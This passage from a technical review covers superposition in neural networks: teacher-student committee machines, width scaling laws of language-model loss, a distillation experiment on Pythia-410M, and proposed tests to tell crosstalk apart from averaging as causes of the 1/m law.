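The most unequal grouping is best because each teacher unit added to a group raises L by less than the previous one. Going from one member to two adds 0.023, while going from four to five adds 0.016. In general, the best of these arrangements uses m − 1 student units to copy one teacher unit each and the last student unit to average the remaining n − m + 1. Şimşek and colleagues prove this and conjecture that no other solution is better when m is a small enough fraction of n. How the student groups the teacher units matters much less than whether it represents all of them, since ignoring four is many times worse than any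 grouping.

The overlaps of teacher unit j with the m student units form a feature vector, so each teacher unit has a feature capacity. The copied units each have capacity 1 and the averaged ones each have capacity 1/(n − m + 1), so the total is m. The student uses all its capacity, but the averaged features have identical feature vectors, so no readout of the hidden units' inputs could tell them apart. The quadratic network of Scherlis and colleagues favors neither dedicated nor shared dimensions when features are equally important and normally distributed, because their kurtosis is 3.

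### What training finds

Şimşek and colleagues simulated gradient descent with vanishingly small steps from 20 random starts at each size. When m was below about 0.46n, every run reached the best copy-and-average solution. The student units first moved together towards the single-unit solution, as on the plateau, and then all but one specialized.

When m was above about 0.6n, every run instead ended in a solution where each student unit imperfectly copies a different teacher unit. Between the lower ratio and 0.6n, either outcome occurred. The imperfect copies had the lower error only when m exceeded about 0.75n, so between 0.6n and 0.75n training always ended in the worse of the two solutions.

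The imperfect copies resemble a solution that Saad and Solla had found for students whose output weights are all 1. Each student unit copies one teacher unit but also has an overlap of about 1/m with every teacher unit that nobody copies. These small overlaps add up to 1 across the student, so the linear parts of the uncopied units are not lost. For large networks, the squared errors are approximately

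- imperfect copies: 0.0150(n − m) + 0.049(n − m)/m
- copy and average: 0.0150(n − m + 1)

Copying and averaging loses the nonlinear part of one more teacher unit than imperfect copying does, because one student unit is used for averaging. Imperfect copying instead slightly distorts every copy. The two errors are equal when n − m is about 0.31m, or m ≈ 0.77n, close to the 0.75n in the simulations. The agreement is partly luck, because these approximations drop terms that matter in small networks. With those terms included, the errors are equal at an m between about 0.81n and 0.85n for the 8 to 16 student units in the simulations.

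With ReLU units, training found similar solutions, but the averaging unit had a negative overlap with the copied teacher units. The error of a single ReLU student grows like n² instead of n. This is probably because ReLU outputs are never negative, so the teacher's average output grows with n, and the student has no bias to match it.

Two recent experiments looked for copying and sharing in larger networks. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), sharing was almost as common as copying, but less accurate. A student with 2,560 hidden units copied 9 percent of the teacher's units, meaning it had a unit with similar weights for each of them. It represented another 7 percent through sharing, without any such match. The student's hidden units could predict a median of 86 percent of the variance in the activity of the copied teacher units and 62 percent for the shared ones.

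*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a teacher whose units are sparse with a student that has an eighth as many units. Each student unit draws 80 percent of its content from roughly 150 teacher units, and each teacher unit puts 80 percent of its content into about 20 student units. The student's output vectors also resemble weighted averages of the teacher's. The committee-machine result predicts that, at this ratio, all but one of the student units would each copy a single teacher unit. Instead, the student has many overlapping averages, as expected from superposition.

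### Dense inputs and rare features

A likely reason for the difference is that in a committee machine every teacher unit responds to every input. An averaging unit then has to stay in its linear range, because many contributions arrive at once. Suppose instead that teacher unit j reads only feature x_j, that features are rarely active, and that g(0) = 0. A single student unit with weight 1 on every feature outputs

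g(x_1 + x_2 + … + x_n)

which equals the teacher's output exactly whenever at most one feature is active. The student keeps the nonlinear part too, and errors occur only when features coincide. Copying then has no advantage on inputs with a single active feature, so the ratios 0.46, 0.6 and 0.75 need not apply to rare features.

Like the quadratic network, the student only has to match a sum. The averaging unit helps it do this but would be useless to an autoencoder.

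The specialization transitions depend on the number of examples, whereas the toy model's phase transitions occur with unlimited data, as features become rarer or the bottleneck widens. With m = n and unlimited data, the specialized student is always best, so units can remain polysemantic only if training fails. The toy model's nearest counterpart to a specialization transition is a switch from pentagons to hexagons, which Chen and colleagues predicted would occur as the training set grows.

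*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) comes closer to the toy model by combining a teacher and student with sparse features and a bottleneck. However, a fixed random matrix compresses the features, and training changes only the computation after that step. The model can therefore show how superposition affects the speed of learning, but not which features come to share a dimension during training.

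### Mean-field theory of hidden units

When hidden units are plentiful, a mean-field theory can describe them without following each one. Suppose the student's output f(x) is the average of the contributions of its m units, and let y(x) be the target. Adding a small contribution φ(x)/m changes the mean squared error by

(2/m) × average of (f(x) − y(x))φ(x)

apart from a term of order 1/m². Each unit therefore responds only to the error left by the network as a whole, not to the weights of any particular other unit. A solution is a distribution of units that is self-consistent: units responding to the output f must together produce the same f.

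In this picture, the unspecialized state is a single cluster of units, and the specialized state has one cluster for each teacher unit. This is appealing for interpretability because a few clusters could explain what thousands of units compute. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel use a related theory to explain how networks trained on modular addition switch abruptly from memorising examples to generalising.

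The approximation needs many units per feature, but in superposition there is less than one. In the example with six teacher units and two student units, removing the averaging unit would raise the error from 0.07 to 1.67, so this one unit has a large effect. The mean-field theories of the toy model avoid this problem by averaging over features instead of units. They work in a narrow bottleneck as long as many features are active at once.

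## Do the predictions hold in language models?

Most of the predictions are hard to test in a language model, because nobody knows its n, K and p. Researchers have tested only one at scale in language models, namely that a network's loss falls in proportion to 1/m when the network stores all its features in superposition.

### Two ways for the loss to depend on width

Liu and colleagues trained the ReLU autoencoder on 1,000 features with p_i proportional to i^(−α) and K = 1, at widths from 10 to 100. They used weight decay to keep each network in one of two regimes.

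In weak superposition, the network stores roughly the m most frequent features and drops the rest. The loss is proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features. If α is above 1 and n is much larger than m, the loss is therefore proportional to m^(−(α−1)). At α = 1.2, doubling the width m lowers the loss by only 13 percent.

In strong superposition, every feature has a vector. The loss comes from crosstalk between features and grows with the squared overlaps of their vectors. If the vectors are spread evenly and the number of features n is much larger than the dimension m, the mean squared overlap is about 1/m, so the loss should also fall as 1/m. Liu and colleagues checked this in networks with 10,240 features whose frequencies fell off exponentially, as a power law with α = 1.2, or linearly. The fitted exponents were 1.01 ± 0.05, 1.0 ± 0.1 and 0.89 ± 0.05, respectively.

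This argument does not solve for W, but the bell-curve theory of Guo and colleagues later gave the same dependence on width for networks above the critical width. The law also fails when frequencies are very unequal, with the exponent rising towards 2(α − 1) above α = 1.5. Liu and colleagues suggest that only about the m²/2 most frequent features keep their overlaps small, so the loss follows the total frequency of the rest.

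### Measurements on open models

To apply this to language models, Liu and colleagues treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as one feature. A language model's last matrix, the language-model head, has one row of m numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The inner product of a row with the model's final hidden vector gives that token's score, so the rows correspond to feature vectors.

They examined four families of models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters: Meta's OPT, OpenAI's GPT-2, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and EleutherAI's Pythia. Every row had a nonzero length, which they interpret as strong superposition. When they scaled the rows to length 1, the mean squared overlap between them fell roughly as 1/m. Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1.

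Language models train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. To connect this to overlaps, Liu and colleagues consider a hidden vector that points exactly along the correct token's row w_i. For small overlaps, the part of the loss that depends on width is then approximately

½ e^(−|w_i|) × sum over j ≠ i of (w_i·w_j / |w_i|)²

This is again proportional to 1/m if row lengths don't depend on width, and the measured lengths varied little with model size.

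Liu and colleagues then measured the loss of each model on four collections of text and fitted

L = C/m^a + constant

with the same C and a throughout but a separate constant for each pairing of model family and text. They found a = 0.91 ± 0.04. They also inferred an exponent for Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling. There, the number of parameters grows as m^2.52, and the part of the loss that depends on model size falls as the number of parameters to the power −0.35. Multiplying the two gives 0.88 ± 0.06.

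The measurements on the head are weaker evidence than these exponents. An untrained head would show the same 1/m trend, because its rows are random vectors. Rows also start with nonzero length, so their length after training is not evidence that storing every token lowered the loss. Shi and colleagues add that measurements on the head do not identify what causes the loss in the rest of the network.

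### Width grows together with depth

Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, and the fit above has no term for depth. If depth grew in proportion to width, a loss caused entirely by too few layers would also fall as 1/m. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the measured loss may come from limited depth.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, separate the two with the formula

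L = A/(training time)^(1/3) + B/m + C/depth + constant

and argue that the exponents are the same for all current language models, while A, B and C depend on the data and architecture. For Chinchilla, they replace training time with the number of training tokens and find B = 381 and C = 2.98. A model with width 1,000 and 16 layers then loses about 0.38 nats per token to limited width and 0.19 to limited depth. (A nat is the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms.)

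When they let the exponents vary, they found 0.87 ± 0.06 for width and 0.97 ± 0.20 for depth. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same kind of formula to Chinchilla and found 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth.

| Fit | Models | Separate depth term | Width exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5, Pythia | No | 0.91 ± 0.04 |
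| Liu and colleagues | Chinchilla | No | 0.88 ± 0.06 |
| Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues | Chinchilla | Yes | 0.98 ± 0.08 |
| Liu and Gore | Chinchilla | Yes | 0.87 ± 0.06 |

The exponent is clearly close to 1, although three of the four estimates are about two standard errors below 1. The last three rows are not independent, because they come from the same set of models. The last two differ mainly in which runs they exclude. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues drop the 40 runs with the highest loss, while Liu and Gore drop the 10 with the least training data. This choice seems to change the estimate by about as much as the statistical error.

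Other model families provide little evidence about the effect of width alone. For Pythia, Liu and Gore determine B, C and the constant from only six models. In the Farseer family, depth is exactly proportional to width, so no fit can separate their effects.

The predictions can also be checked against the best shape for a model of fixed size. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to m² × depth, where m is the width. If the loss falls as 1/m and 1/depth, the best width and depth both grow as the cube root of the number of parameters. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained small language models in 152 shapes, with 0.3 to 50 million parameters. The best depth grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.46. At that rate, a model 100 times larger needs 8.3 times as many layers, while the inverse laws predict 4.6 times as many. The result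 shows that the inverse laws do not extend to models this small, but it does not refute them, because they describe large, well-trained models.

### Other explanations for the same law

Averaging also gives a 1/m law. If m units estimate the same quantity with independent errors, their average has 1/m the variance of a single unit's estimate. Liu and colleagues consider this explanation less relevant to language models because it assumes that a network has more units than it needs. But Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues explain the 1/depth law by many similar layers averaging out their errors, though they say they cannot rigorously exclude other mechanisms. If layers can be redundant, redundancy across the width is hard to rule out without a test.

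Another possibility is that models leave some features out. This explanation fails if the features are tokens, because at α = 1 the loss would fall only logarithmically with width. But the relevant features may not be tokens. If their frequencies followed a power law with α ≈ 1.9, weak superposition would also give an exponent of 0.9.

Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, show that overlapping vectors alone do not produce a 1/m law. Their model predicts the next token from the current one. It gives each of n tokens a fixed random vector of width m and learns the best linear map from these vectors to next-token probabilities. With plenty of data and α = 1, the excess squared error over a model of unlimited width, as a fraction of its maximum, is

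log(n/m) / log n

when m is much smaller than n. Dropping all but the m most frequent tokens gives the same fraction. With 50,000 tokens, doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 lowers the error by 18 percent, whereas a 1/m law would halve it. For α above 1, the error falls as m^(−(α−1)), the same power as in weak superposition. Enoch and Dohmatob found close agreement with models trained on two collections of real text.

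Like the linear baseline, this model has no nonlinear function to filter the crosstalk. A language model has nonlinear layers and learns its vectors, so the result does not rule out superposition as the cause of the 1/m law, but it does mean that small overlaps in the head are not enough to explain the law.

### A loss floor in distilled models

Even if superposition causes the 1/m law, the law should hold only above the critical width. If tokens are the features and one is active at a time, the critical width K log(n/K) is about 11 for a vocabulary of 50,000, and every language model is far wider than that. Sarkar and Deka use features inside the network instead and get a very different critical width.

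They trained sparse autoencoders with 32,768 units on three layers of Pythia-410M, which has width 1,024. At layer 12, 28,665 units were active on more than one token in 100,000, and on average 218 were active at once. Using these as n and K gives a critical width of

218 × log(28,665/218) ≈ 1,065

They then distilled the model, training five narrower or equally wide students to match its output probabilities. According to their theory, a student of width m keeps the 26.9m most important features and loses the rest, so its loss cannot fall below a certain floor. To compare this floor with the measured loss, they multiply it by a fitted constant and add the loss of the widest student, 0.586 nats. The table compares the two without this added baseline:

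| Student width | Features predicted to fit | Final loss, nats per token | Loss above that of the widest student | Predicted floor, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,446 | 1.320 | 0.734 | 0.713 |
| 256 | 6,892 | 1.008 | 0.422 | 0.359 |
| 512 | 13,784 | 0.733 | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| 768 | 20,676 | 0.652 | 0.066 | 0.014 |
| 1,024 | 27,568 | 0.586 | 0 | 0.001 |

With both the multiplier and the baseline fitted, the prediction explains 99.3 percent of the variance between students, but the fit uses two constants and only five points. A straight line in 1/m, also with two constants, explains about 98 percent. Sarkar and Deka also fit a power of the width plus a constant. That fit has an exponent of 0.47 and no critical width, and it explains 99.8 percent.

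No student was wider than the critical width of 1,065, so the experiment could not show whether the loss behaves differently above it. The widest student has the same shape as its teacher and could have matched it with zero loss, so its loss of 0.586 nats must come from training rather than a lack of dimensions. The students were trained on about half a billion tokens, nearly 600 times fewer than Pythia, and training the narrowest student for a third longer lowered its loss by another 2.8 percent.

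The estimate of the critical width is also uncertain. It is nearly proportional to K, the average number of active features, which depends on how strongly the sparse autoencoder's training penalises activity. For layer 8, the paper gives K as about 7,400 in one place and 234.9 in another. The first figure would give a critical width of about 10,600 instead of 1,147.

The sparse autoencoder found 28,665 features in 1,024 dimensions, although the formula predicts that only 27,568 fit. A sparse autoencoder can find only features that the network represents, so this small discrepancy shows that the formula is not a strict limit. The formula also counts only dropped features and ignores crosstalk among the others, even though crosstalk is still large at the critical width in the theory of Guo and colleagues.

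Sarkar and Deka trained linear classifiers to detect six broad properties, such as whether a text is in French. Even for students of width 128, accuracy changed by only a few percentage points. They suggest that many small features support each property and that the loss comes from thousands of these features. They leave a more direct test, which would look for individual features that disappear as students get narrower, to future work.

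### Which measurement would separate the explanations?

We cannot identify the cause from the exponent alone, because superposition and averaging both predict an exponent of 1. The size of the loss would be a stronger test, but predicting it requires n, K and a way to convert squared error into nats.

A more promising approach is to hold depth and data fixed and increase the width m past the number of features n. The mean squared overlap of a tight frame is approximately 1/m − 1/n. A free constant in a fit absorbs the −1/n term, but loss from overlaps must stop falling once m reaches n, whereas loss from averaging should keep falling.

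This test would take little compute with models that read text one byte at a time, because their vocabulary has only 256 tokens. Sun and colleagues trained such models, and one with 50 million parameters and 12 layers would be about 590 dimensions wide. However, they varied width and depth together to keep the number of parameters fixed, so their results do not isolate the effect of width. If the loss kept falling as 1/m at widths m above 256 and fixed depth, interference between tokens could not be the cause, though interference between other features still could be.

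Artificial text with known features would remove that ambiguity, because researchers could also change how many features there are, how often they occur and how many are active at once:

| Cause of the loss | Width exponent | Effect of more unequal frequencies | Loss as width passes n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosstalk with all features stored | 1 | Exponent stays near 1 up to α ≈ 1.5 | Stops falling |
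| Dropped features | α − 1, for α above 1 | Exponent rises | Stops falling |
| Averaging of independent errors | 1 | Exponent stays at 1 | Keeps falling |

Varying the number of active features, K, could provide a further test. Guo and colleagues predict that the loss grows nearly as K² well above the critical width and in proportion to K well below it. The test would need large K. Liu and colleagues found that the loss grew roughly in proportion to K in networks that store all features, but they used K between 1 and about 7.5, which is too small for crosstalk to follow a bell curve.

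A network trained on artificial text might still form features its designers did not plan, such as one for a frequent pair of tokens. Researchers would therefore also need to measure crosstalk inside the trained networks and check, as Shi and colleagues propose, whether it predicts how the loss changes with width and feature frequencies.
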